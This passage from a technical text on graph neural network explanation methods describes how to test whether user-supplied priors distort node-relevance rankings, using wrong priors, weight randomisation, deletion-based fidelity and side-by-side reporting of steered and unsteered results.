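A **deliberately wrong prior** measures how easily the explanation can be misled. This works best on graphs with a planted signal, where the user can give high weights to nodes that have no effect on the label. If those nodes then rank first, a prior of the same strength could also hide a real signal. Varying the strength shows where the ranking starts to change. In the path graph, the order of A and C reverses as soon as the weight falls below 0.5, so a user who halves a weight on a vague suspicion is already at the threshold. Randomising the model's weights is a useful further test, because a steered explanation that stays the same afterwards depends little on what the model learned.

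Deletion tests compare the steered and unsteered rankings on the original model. One measure is fidelity, defined here as the fall in the predicted class's probability when the user deletes the selected nodes. Both rankings should select the same number of nodes, and the test must not use the prior. If the steered ranking has lower fidelity, the prior has made the explanation less faithful. If their fidelity is equal within the error margins, the user can choose the ranking that is easier to read. Deletion can produce unnatural graphs. Structural knowledge can help with this without biasing the explanation, for instance if the user removes whole functional groups instead of single atoms.

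Agreement with outside evidence supports an explanation only if that evidence was not used to build the prior. In their proposed reporting checklist, Allemailem and colleagues similarly ask researchers to check whether the evidence overlaps with the model's training data, and to test how sensitive the explanation is to node degree and to the source of the edges. Nobody has yet tested whether the checklist leads to better explanations.

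The simplest safeguard is to report the unsteered result alongside the steered one, with the prior weights and any relevance left unassigned. For the path graph, readers could compare 2, 0 and 4 with 3, 0 and 3 and see that the prior had moved one unit of relevance from C to A.
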